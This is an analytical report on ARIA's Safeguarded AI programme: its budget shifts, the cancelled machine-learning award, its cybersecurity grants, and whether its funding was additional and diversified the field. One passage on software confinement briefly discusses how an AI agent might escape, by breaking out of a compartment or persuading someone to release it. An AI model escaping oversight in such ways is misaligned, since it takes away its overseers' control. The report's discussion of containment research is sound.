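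This reasoning is stronger for some of the team's tasks than for others. Searching for proofs about software resembles programming, so METR's results are relevant to it. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which general-purpose language models had to write a program and prove that it met each specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. But the team would also have trained controllers that a verifier could certify, and progress on software tasks is much weaker evidence about that work. AI companies also have less commercial reason to train such controllers.

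The cancellation also changed the programme's approach to secrecy. Under the 2024 plan, the machine-learning team would have worked in a secure environment and released its methods only after careful review. ARIA now hopes that AI companies will use its open-source tools to train their models.

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools, raising the total tools budget, including theory and social science, to about £41 million, or 69% of the programme. It did not publish how much of the £18 million was for theory, but even if all of it was, theory's share of the programme would have risen only to 40%.

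Much of the state money probably went into software, judging by Ammann's description of the expanded tools. One aim is to give teams of AI agents a database that can reject any claim submitted without a proof. Any theorem in the database would then be true, if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different proofs at once, and the database would record the failed attempts.

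### A new thesis and a new director

By May 2026 Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, had replaced Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in mid-October, but on 2 December the team list on its programme page included Dalrymple and no director. The notice of Ammann's appointment was still there, and ARIA gave no explanation, so it's unclear whether Ammann had left.

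Ammann's thesis puts cybersecurity first and physical systems later. ARIA had originally wanted to demonstrate an alternative to the chatbot, in which a company would keep its most powerful model behind a gatekeeper and release only plans or controllers that came with a proof. This reduces the danger only if companies don't also sell direct access to the same kind of model. ARIA concluded that companies would sell such access, saying that events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

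Dalrymple had meant the physical demonstrations to help bring about an international agreement on gatekeepers. Ammann was less hopeful about such an agreement, so the demonstrations also lost much of their strategic purpose.

ARIA therefore dropped its plan for a second round of applications in areas such as energy. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams took part in the applications work. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. Ammann still wants to apply the tools to energy and transport as they mature, perhaps through another call in 2027, but the programme ends that year, which leaves very little time to get a certified controller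 into a working grid.

Ammann's plan also depends more openly than Dalrymple's on progress elsewhere in AI safety. Ammann accepts that, even with a checker to catch bad proofs, how much AI agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Dalrymple's gatekeeper was partly a way to get useful work out of AI systems that might not be steerable at all.

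### The cybersecurity awards

On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for verified software. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build security-critical components and prove that they have the intended security properties. A red team, paid £2 million to £3 million, would try to break the components.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while a red team is free to watch. The red team then attacks the component for a week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. ARIA expected most teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The longest projects have room for about eight cycles, so their computing could cost as much as £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical award. Much of the money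 will therefore pay for AI systems to search for proofs.

ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, more projects and more money than it had planned. The projects' aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA then kept the call open for more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off, with decisions due by the end of November. At the start of December, ARIA's programme page still listed only the original eight projects, and ARIA had not confirmed dates for the next cycle.

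The published figures now add up to more than £59 million. The tools, at £41 million, and the cybersecurity projects, at £22 million, come to £63 million before counting the nine applications teams or the machine-learning proposals. Some of the budgets in ARIA's calls were ceilings or estimates, so ARIA may have spent less than it offered on some of the tools. Each part's share of the money can only be approximate until ARIA publishes what it spent.

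### AI safety or secure software

The best case for calling Safeguarded AI a programme on secure software starts with its latest funding. The eight new projects are about software and hardware that people already use or could soon use, and ARIA judged applicants partly on whether they could get their work widely adopted. ARIA has also moved the programme from the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI", where it was in June 2026, to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where it was by October.

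ARIA's main argument for the call is that proofs can remove the advantage attackers have over defenders. At present a defender has to protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one that works. But a program can do only what its code and hardware allow, so if a proof confines it to the behaviour its designers intended, there is no bug left to exploit. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an appeal for applicants, likens the necessary effort to the campaign against the millennium bug. Secure software would be worth building even if no AI system ever deceived anyone, which is roughly why Hatfield-Dodds didn't count it as an AI safety agenda in itself.

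The argument is sound but has limits, which ARIA concedes. The specification may be incomplete, and attackers can target whatever lies beneath the verified layer. A compiler, for example, can introduce a flaw into correct code. ARIA's estimate that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year is less convincing. It rests on rough estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime and of the share that doesn't depend on tricking people or compromising suppliers. To get the full benefit, people would also have to replace most of the world's vulnerable software.

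The best case for calling it AI safety is that software also confines AI agents. In the HACMS tests, attackers who had complete control of one compartment of a quadcopter's computer could not get out of it. The same kind of proof would limit what an AI agent in that compartment could do, whatever its goals, which was much of the appeal of guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA's call also mentioned protecting the software that runs AI models. A proof of confinement would close off one important means of escape, but it wouldn't help if the agent persuaded someone to let it out or did harm with access that people had deliberately given it.

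Safeguarded AI is now mainly a programme on formal methods, and its largest application is secure software. At least one of the eight new projects aims to contain AI agents, which is a real contribution to AI safety, but it is engineering rather than theory. The budget for the 22 theory projects was about a quarter of what the cybersecurity projects received, and only Kosoy's project clearly continues a line of research that began in AI alignment.

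## How much of the money was additional

ARIA's £59 million helped guaranteed-safe AI only to the extent that the field would have had less money without it. If a mathematician would have won the same grant from another funder, ARIA's grant changed little except the source of the money. Premise 5, that the money was additional, is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. But a simple calculation shows what one would need to know, and which missing number matters most.

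### The calculation

Additional funding, A, is what the programme spent, corrected for what would have happened otherwise:

> A = S − R − W + C

- S is the programme's spending.
- R (replacement) is what its recipients would have received elsewhere for the same work.
- W (withdrawal) is what other funders took away from the rest of the field because of the programme.
- C (crowding in) is what other funders added because of it.

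Each lost pound should count only once. Suppose a foundation would have given Kosoy £50,000 but keeps the money because ARIA is paying. That £50,000 counts in R because Kosoy is one of ARIA's recipients. If the foundation then gives the £50,000 to someone else working on guaranteed-safe AI, that gift counts in C, and the field has lost no money.

This table uses ARIA's first call for theorists, which had a budget of up to £3.5 million, as an example. Nobody has measured R, W or C for that call, so the values in the table are hypothetical.

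| Quantity | Low case | High case | Difference it makes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, spending | £3.5 million | £3.5 million | none |
| R, replacement | £1.75 million | £0.35 million | £1.4 million |
| W, withdrawal | £0.35 million | £0 | £0.35 million |
| C, crowding in | £0 | £0.7 million | £0.7 million |
| **A, additional funding** | **£1.4 million** | **£3.85 million** | **£2.45 million** |

In the low case only 40% of the money is additional. In the high case the field gains 10% more than ARIA spent.

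Replacement makes the most difference, twice as much as crowding in. Different numbers would change the ratio, but probably not the order. Funders were giving guaranteed-safe AI very little, so they had little to withdraw. Crowding in happens only if a donor notices the programme and gives because of it. Replacement could be anything from nothing to the whole £3.5 million, because most of the recipients were academics who could have applied elsewhere.

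R also depends on what counts as "the same work". Category theorists lead ten of the 22 theory projects, and they might well have found money for category theory, but would have been much less likely to find it for a language in which engineers can state and prove that a power grid is safe. Premise 5 is about guaranteed-safe AI, so the narrower description is the right one, and it makes R smaller.

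### Money, work and results

Additional money doesn't always buy additional work. Suppose ARIA pays for four days of a professor's week, and nobody else would have paid for research on guaranteed-safe AI. The money is additional to the field. But if the professor keeps proving theorems that were already planned, under a new project title, the work is not additional. If the professor changes direction but an AI company would have reached the same result six months later, ARIA's funding has brought the result forward by six months.

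Some of the money may also go to other activities. ALTER, the non-profit that hosted Kosoy's project, had grants from Open Philanthropy and from two grantors of the Survival and Flourishing Fund that it could spend only on AI policy. ALTER (2025) reported that its income from contracts and overheads, notably from ARIA and the research organisation RAND, had no such restrictions. This gave it some freedom to work in other areas and to lobby. The part of ARIA's payment that covered overheads didn't fund any mathematics, though overheads are a normal part of research funding and the amount was probably small.

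How much of the £59 million was additional also depends on what ARIA would otherwise have done with it. ARIA had £800 million to spend over five years, as TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reports, and Safeguarded AI took about 7% of it. Without Safeguarded AI, ARIA would probably have spent the money on something else. The month before, for example, it had launched a programme that aimed to train AI systems at a thousandth of the current cost.

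Safeguarded AI added nearly the same amount to guaranteed-safe AI whether it is compared with no programme or with another ARIA programme, since one on cheaper training would have given the field little or nothing. For British research as a whole, it added up to £59 million compared with no programme, but compared with another ARIA programme it added nothing and only moved money between subjects. People who think AI is advancing too fast might still count that as a gain if the alternative was to make powerful AI cheaper to train.

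### Who else would have paid the theorists

Kosoy's funding is the best documented of any theory project's. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $316,900 for ALTER from Lightspeed Grants, specifically for learning-theoretic research. It also lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $320,000 from the Future Fund, though most of the Future Fund money was returned. So philanthropists were paying for this research before ARIA arrived, but not very dependably.

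Philanthropic funders were also paying for learning-theoretic alignment research to grow. At the end of 2023, ALTER reported that a separate US project it was supporting had hired Gergely Szucs to do this research. By mid-2024, the project had also hired Alexander Appel. MIRI was moving away from mathematical safety research at the time. ALTER wrote that it was very excited about ARIA's new funding, and it was also applying to other organisations, partly on behalf of Kosoy's work.

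ARIA then became one of several funders. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the research group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a random draw decides who chooses the recipient. The page has no date, but it names only Kosoy and Appel as members, so it was probably written after Szucs left in 2025. Arb Research's review also lists the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving as funders of the agenda.

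Kosoy does not say how much each funder gave. If ARIA's award was close to the average of £160,000 and lasted a year, it covered about half of the $400,000. Without ARIA, other funders might have provided some of that money, since they had supported the agenda for years and most kept paying after ARIA joined. MIRI still contributed even though its priorities had changed.

On the other hand, Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. This is only weak evidence that donors had lost interest. Kosoy posted the request on Manifund, where the average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, going by the totals in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and a researcher costs much more than that. Some donors may also have passed it over because the group already had state funding, which would be a small case of crowding out. Without ARIA, Kosoy's group would probably have carried on with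 less money, so part of the award was probably additional.

Philanthropists would have been less likely to fund the other 21 projects, since none of them clearly belongs to AI alignment. For most, the alternative was a research council, the kind of public body that gives British universities many of their grants. In ARIA's list of projects, 16 of the 21 have leaders at universities, 13 of them in Britain. The list gives their titles and employers but not their other grants.

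Even a full record of those grants would show only which leaders were good at winning money, not whether a council would have paid for these particular projects. ARIA asked applicants how their proposals differed from what they would have done without its funding. Their answers would be better evidence about R, although applicants had an incentive to exaggerate the difference.

Research councils also have limited budgets. If ARIA funds a strong applicant, a council can fund the next one instead. Mathematics as a whole then loses nothing, but guaranteed-safe AI loses out unless the next applicant works on it.

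The leaders of the remaining six projects work outside universities. Two, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, are listed as independent researchers, and the others work at small organisations such as Topos Research UK and Hashberg Ltd. These leaders probably had fewer places to apply for funding than an Oxford professor, so ARIA's money is more likely to have been additional for them.

Few other funders could have replaced the state's money for the programme as a whole. Spread over three and a half years, £59 million is about $22 million a year. That is more than Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave to AI safety in 2025, according to the bulletin's estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have had to commit more than 60% of its giving. Coefficient Giving could easily have afforded the programme, but its call for proposals that year left out formal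 verification.

### Whether ARIA attracted other donors

The clearest candidate for crowding in is Atlas Computing, the non-profit that received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy. It formed in October 2023 and raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs, a technology company. In its launch announcement, Atlas Computing described part of its work as building an ecosystem around ARIA's programme and said it had received no money from ARIA.

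Atlas wanted to prepare the market for whatever ARIA produced. It planned tools that would turn old code or plain English into formal specifications, and then generate programs with proofs that they met those specifications. Atlas argued that a government department would be easier to persuade to adopt ARIA's tools if it was already using similar ones by the time ARIA's programme ended. Atlas also considered a competition to predict whether molecules were toxic, as a step towards a specification language for biochemistry.

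Some or all of this money might have come without ARIA. Atlas's chief executive, Evan Miyazono, had worked closely with Dalrymple at Protocol Labs, so Protocol Labs was backing a former colleague whose ideas it probably already knew. Atlas also formed about six months before ARIA announced the programme's £59 million, and Miyazono might have started a similar organisation around the same ideas if ARIA had not existed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had at least helped to start one organisation in guaranteed-safe AI, although Dougherty thought in early 2025 that the fund was not taking part in the field.

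More donors followed. In April 2025 Atlas gathered about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy for a summit on guaranteed-safe AI. Miyazono (2025) later reported in *Atlas Computing updates* that there was interest in large, well-funded efforts to verify software with AI, and hoped that a big collaboration would result. By then Atlas was sending Schmidt Sciences monthly reports on a tool for writing and checking specifications, a kind of tool that philanthropists had mostly neglected.

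But the sums are small compared with ARIA's. Atlas's first $1 million and its later known gifts total about $2.6 million, and that may count some money twice. Even if ARIA's programme had caused all those gifts, they would have added only a little more than 3% to its £59 million.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, could make a bigger difference to C. It launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In August LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms that might also help with drug discovery. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that the grant brought LawZero's total funding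 above $35 million.

Arb Research lists ARIA among the funders of Scientist AI, LawZero's main project, so the project has both state and philanthropic funding. If ARIA's interest had persuaded donors to give even a tenth of LawZero's first $30 million, that would be $3 million, more than Atlas is known to have raised from all sources.

There is little reason to think ARIA's programme led donors to fund Bengio's Scientist AI. Bengio was calling for quantitative safety guarantees before ARIA announced the programme, and donors may just have wanted to back him, since he has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Scientist AI is also only partly guaranteed-safe AI, because it aims at a system that makes honest probabilistic predictions and doesn't necessarily prove anything.

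A donor's statement that ARIA led it to give more or less would be far better evidence. Atlas and LawZero named their donors in these announcements but did not explain the donors' motives. ARIA, companies and philanthropies all put money into the UK Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up. This shows that joint funding is possible, but the project covers alignment research in general. Dalrymple also wanted partner organisations to help pay for the £18 million machine-learning award, but ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner.

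### Evidence from other research funding

Economists have measured how private funders respond to public money in much larger fields. The main difficulty is that a strong university attracts both kinds of funding, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* addresses this by following each American university over time and using an instrumental variable, something that changes a university's federal funding and should affect its other funding only through that change. It found that an extra federal dollar led to an extra 33 cents from other sources. According to NBER's *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D*, the study covered 272 universities for nearly a decade, and earlier studies had found only eight cents.

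Applying those rates to ARIA's £3.5 million would give a C of between £0.3 million and £1.2 million, a range that includes the £0.7 million in the hypothetical high case. But the comparison probably makes ARIA look better than it should, because life scientists can turn to medical charities, drug companies and state governments, while researchers in guaranteed-safe AI have only a few possible donors.

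The study also suggests that a federal grant signals quality, which would matter most for less prestigious universities. An ARIA award might therefore help an independent researcher attract donors but not help a well-known professor. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman also found, in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, that federal money attracted other funding, in amounts that varied by field.

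*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, uses a different design and gives a less encouraging picture. It examines what happened to researchers when public funding fell. The study used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, and its main analysis followed about 18,000 people. It compared researchers whose narrow field temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding with researchers whose fields did not.

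The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did. In fields that receive any private money, their private funding rose by 29%, so private funders replaced some of the lost federal money. This suggests that some of ARIA's recipients would have found other money without ARIA, so R is unlikely to be zero.

The research changed along with its funding, however. The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers and became roughly twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. Babina and colleagues think this is mainly because companies want to own the results they pay for. ARIA, by contrast, requires its theory projects to publish openly by default. If a company had paid the same people, the field might have received as much money but fewer results that everyone was free to use.

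These findings apply unevenly to the theory call. The private money in the study came from companies, which have little obvious reason to fund category theory. They may be more willing to fund a method for certifying controllers, so replacement was probably more likely for the control and verification projects.

Ordinary donors seem to react in a more complicated way. *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023) examined every private donation to a large public university between 1938 and 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation led to more donations but a smaller average donation. This is weak evidence about ARIA, because graduates who give to their former university are not choosing between research agendas. A foundation that considers AI safety grants one by one is much more likely to notice that somebody else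 is already funding the same work.

For the theory call, then, W was probably close to zero and C was probably small. If both were zero, A would be between £1.75 million and £3.15 million for the values of R in the table, or 50% to 90% of what ARIA budgeted for the call. The upper part of that range seems more likely for research aimed specifically at guaranteed-safe AI, which few other funders wanted to fund.

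### The price of a new topic

Whether the additional money bought additional work depends largely on whether the theorists changed what they were doing. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change the direction of scientists' work. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen, much as ARIA did.

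To make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation, a funder must offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an earlier version of Myers's study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers calls this change a "qualitatively small difference". The model behind the figure allows for the fact that scientists consider who else is likely to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* adds that scientists respond much more to a call that is close to their existing work.

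ARIA's average theory award was roughly a fifth of that extra $1 million, yet ARIA filled 22 projects. This leaves two explanations. Mathematicians may be cheaper to redirect than medical researchers, which is plausible because they have no laboratory to re-equip. Or ARIA may have recruited people who hardly had to change their research, which fits its decision to aim the call at people already working on its themes.

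Both explanations are probably partly true. A researcher who already studied string diagrams (a way of drawing mathematical processes) could join the programme without learning a new field. The programme added a new purpose and regular meetings at which the theorists had to make their separate languages compatible. ARIA planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, which their usual funders would have been less likely to ask for. This coordination may be the part of the work most likely to be additional.

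The effect of the funding may not last. Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019) describes a comparison between scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. If ARIA's theorists behave the same way, many will have gone back to their old questions by about 2030.

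Myers's study also offers ARIA some encouragement, because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants appeared to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost of attracting them. But productive people are scarce, and the time they give ARIA comes out of other work. Babina and colleagues note that public money can distort research when the supply of researchers is slow to grow. If ARIA pays for most of a verification expert's week, another verification project may lose that expert.

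### ARIA's own test

ARIA requires each programme to seek a capability that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", a condition that appears in both Dalrymple's original thesis and Ammann's revised one. In its annual report for 2023/24, ARIA says breakthroughs in its chosen areas might otherwise not happen because the ideas are too speculative, too hard or too interdisciplinary.

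The rule is stricter than the formula for money because it is about results. A programme could spend millions that nobody else would have given and still fail it, if somebody else would have produced the same result without that money. But ARIA applies the rule to itself, and must do so before anyone knows how the research will turn out. Dalrymple's evidence in 2024 was that very little effort was going into quantitative guarantees, which didn't show that this would still be true by 2027.

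The machine-learning award is the clearest test of the rule. ARIA cancelled it because Dalrymple had come to expect many of the necessary abilities "to come online soon by default". Most of the £18 million would probably have been additional funding, since there is no sign of another funder ready to give a non-profit that much for this work, but much less of it would have produced additional results.

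ARIA deserves credit for stopping, since a public agency could easily have kept to its plan. But it thought the award necessary in 2024 and no longer did by late 2025, which shows how quickly such judgements can go out of date.

The same question applies to what replaced it. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. He said he turned to this kind of software because information technology projects get results sooner and because people will need tools to oversee AI systems as those systems carry out longer and more complex research. Both are good reasons to want the work done, but neither shows that companies would not do it themselves, especially as AI makes proofs cheaper to produce.

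A better argument is that ARIA could influence what companies do. Dalrymple reported that AI developers were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on. If ARIA releases open tools and worked examples, such as a verified firewall, companies could use them to train models to write programs with proofs. Companies would then do most of the work, but some of it would happen because ARIA had made it easier. This is plausible, but ARIA cannot show it until companies use the tools for training.

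The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that work left to companies may be less open. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues open with this example, and their results suggest that less of the research is open when company money replaces public money. Abilities that arrive "by default" may likewise come inside a commercial model that outsiders can use but not inspect.

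### What philanthropy had already paid for

Philanthropists had supported some of the people and ideas behind the programme before ARIA spent anything. That support affects how much credit ARIA deserves for any results, but it doesn't change A, because the money had already been spent.

The most specific example is Kosoy and Appel's theory of uncertainty. Dalrymple's thesis cites it among the starting points for ARIA's theorists and describes it as motivated entirely by AI safety. Kosoy's supporters included MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy supplied much of MIRI's budget for several years, so some of its money may have reached this research indirectly.

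However, that contribution was not wholly additional by the standard this section has applied to ARIA. Computer scientists had independently found much the same structure, so ARIA could have taken the mathematics from them, though it might then have had one fewer theorist who could explain its use in alignment.

Other links are less direct. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote the 2024 position paper that gave guaranteed-safe AI its name. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, funded Russell's work on value alignment in 2015. Dalrymple, who came partly from business, helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin before joining ARIA.

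Most of the technical material came from elsewhere. Dalrymple, for instance, cited a 2007 paper in a control engineering journal for barrier certificates, and he compared the whole project to HACMS, which DARPA had funded. Philanthropists had paid for little of this mathematics, but they had done more to support the small community that wanted to use it to make advanced AI safe. Without that community, ARIA might never have asked category theorists to work on the problem.

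## Whether one state programme makes funding diverse

Even if most of ARIA's money was additional, the field may still depend heavily on one funder. Premise 6 says that it now depends less on any single one, and "diversification" could mean at least four things here:

- more funders, so that a researcher whom one of them turns down can try another
- less concentrated money, so that no single funder's departure would be ruinous
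- independent judgements, so that funders don't all make the same mistake
- bets that don't fail together, so that whatever ruins one line of research or one source of money leaves the others standing

A programme can make funding diverse in one way without making it diverse in others. If ten donors pool their money and let one panel choose the projects, researchers still depend on that panel's judgement. A foundation can split its budget between two unrelated approaches, but both lose their funding if it closes.

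A simple formula shows how much independence is worth. Suppose two funders each have a probability q of wrongly rejecting a good project:

> Pr(both reject it) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the funders' mistakes. If q is 60% and the funders decide independently, ρ is 0 and both will reject a good project 36% of the time. This rises to 48% if ρ is 0.5, and to 60% if ρ is 1, when having a second funder to apply to doesn't help.

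The formula also works for lines of research if q is the chance that each one fails. If two approaches each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety funders, so the evidence about it is indirect, but concentration is easier to estimate.

### How concentrated the money is

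A plain count of funders is misleading when one is far larger than the rest. The effective number of funders, N, corrects for this by dividing one by the sum of the squared funding shares:

> N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If two funders each give half the money, N is 2. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, N is only 1.2.

The table applies this to rough estimates of philanthropic giving to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, and the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Lightcone Commons is a grants fund that started in 2026. The table counts ARIA's programme as $22 million a year.

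| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
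| **Effective number without ARIA** | **1.7** | **2.6** |
| **Effective number with ARIA** | **1.9** | **2.7** |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 75% of the money in the table. A share that large keeps N below 1.8, however many small funders provide the rest. Adding ARIA raises N from 1.73 to 1.87, mainly by reducing Coefficient Giving's share to 72%. Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund together gave perhaps $19 million, and adding them instead of ARIA would raise N to 1.85.

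In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation adds about 0.6 to the effective number of funders, while ARIA adds less than 0.1. Longview's expected growth adds about as much as the OpenAI Foundation does.

All these figures are uncertain. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes, and the table counts half of this as AI safety funding, which is an assumption. Some money may be counted twice because one funder gives through another. The table also leaves out government institutes and the AI companies' own safety teams.

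The totals cover governance and training as well as research. If Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covered only its $150 million of technical safety grants, N would be 2.9 without ARIA and 3.3 with it. That calculation is too favourable to ARIA, because the other funders' totals would still include governance.

What counts as one funder is also debatable. Several donors give through Longview, but one team advises them. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is also an early backer of Lightcone Commons. So is Dustin Moskovitz, whose family fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The Commons uses a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for choosing grants. The Commons gives applicants another place to apply, but it adds less independence than counting it as a separate funder would suggest.

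### Guaranteed-safe AI on its own

Within guaranteed-safe AI, ARIA has the opposite effect and makes funding more concentrated. No one has published yearly totals for the field, but suppose four philanthropic donors each gave it $500,000 a year. Adding ARIA's $22 million would reduce the effective number of funders from 4 to 1.2, although the field would have 12 times as much money.

That is no reason to regret the money, since researchers can still apply to the same four donors. But in this example ARIA supplies more than 90% of the field's funding, and most of the new work would stop if ARIA left and nobody replaced it. ARIA might no longer be dominant if the field were defined to include all of LawZero's work.

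The largest recent commitment to theory-heavy safety work as a whole is philanthropic. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, which also covers experiments, is about twice the size of ARIA's entire programme. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, although Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results. Much of the newest alignment theory therefore depends on Coefficient Giving, just as guaranteed-safe AI depends mostly on ARIA.

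### How independently ARIA judges

ARIA backed an approach that Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals had left out, which is some evidence of independent judgement. But Dalrymple, one of the people behind the decision, had drawn on theory that philanthropists had helped to fund, and wrote the 2024 position paper with prominent members of the safety community. Someone from that community may share its opinion of which risks matter while disagreeing about how to reduce them.

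ARIA also has its own preferences. Its call for theorists leaned towards category theory, much as Coefficient Giving's list of research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. But a funder with different preferences can help by noticing work that the other would miss, which lowers ρ in the formula above even if ARIA makes just as many mistakes.

The difference in mandate is clearer. A foundation can decide for itself that preventing an AI catastrophe matters most and pay for that work anywhere. The law that created ARIA requires it to benefit the United Kingdom through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. Grid balancing and secure software fit that duty well.

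ARIA also answers to politicians. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned how funding American technology and venture capital firms served ARIA's legal purpose. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. The criticism concerned other ARIA programmes, but the same pressure could lead the agency to prefer projects with visible British benefits over long-term theory.

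ARIA is accountable to the public, but like Coefficient Giving, it lets a few people act quickly on their own judgement. Its designers wanted to free it from "red tape", and a handful of people decided in a few conversations to cancel the £18 million machine-learning award. Coefficient Giving decided on the much larger Resolution grant within six weeks of the first conversation. ARIA's selection process therefore differs less from a foundation's than one might expect of a government body.

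ARIA has also begun choosing projects alongside private funders. In 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call for research on safety when many AI agents interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects can receive up to $1 million, and Schmidt Sciences runs the process. One criterion is "philanthropic fit", meaning that a market or coordination failure makes a commercial solution unlikely.

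The call draws on another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, and doesn't affect who selected the theorists for Safeguarded AI. Joint calls save applicants time and can pay for projects that no partner would fund alone. But if every funder reads the same proposals and uses the same criteria, an unusual idea has fewer separate chances to be funded.

### Money that could disappear together

The case that state money makes funding more diverse is stronger for financial risk. Several philanthropic funders have wealth tied to AI companies, and more may soon. Smith cites an estimate that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that spending 10% of this each year would come to roughly $40 billion across all causes.

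That money depends on the listings, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. It also depends on what the shares are worth afterwards. If investors lost confidence in AI, the OpenAI Foundation and many new donors could have less to give at the same time, possibly just as AI companies were cutting their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving's current budget is less exposed to Anthropic. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the Anthropic stake of Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, at about $500 million in November 2025, compared with some $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation. The couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

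A fall in AI share prices would not directly reduce ARIA's budget. A change in government priorities could, but the two needn't happen together, so ARIA does diversify funding in this respect. But the British state isn't wholly separate from AI companies. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a government biosecurity initiative.

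The research also overlaps. ARIA's teams and Resolution take different approaches to safety, but both plan to use AI systems for much of the work. Resolution warns that developers may keep their best models from outsiders for long periods, by choice or because others also have a say in who gets access. Such restrictions could slow both programmes at once.

### How long ARIA's bet will last

Safeguarded AI is due to run until the end of 2027, but parts of it have already finished. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. One was Kosoy's, the only project that clearly came from AI alignment. These projects may have ended on schedule, since ARIA had planned to finish the second phase of theory that month. The only funding still open was for cybersecurity.

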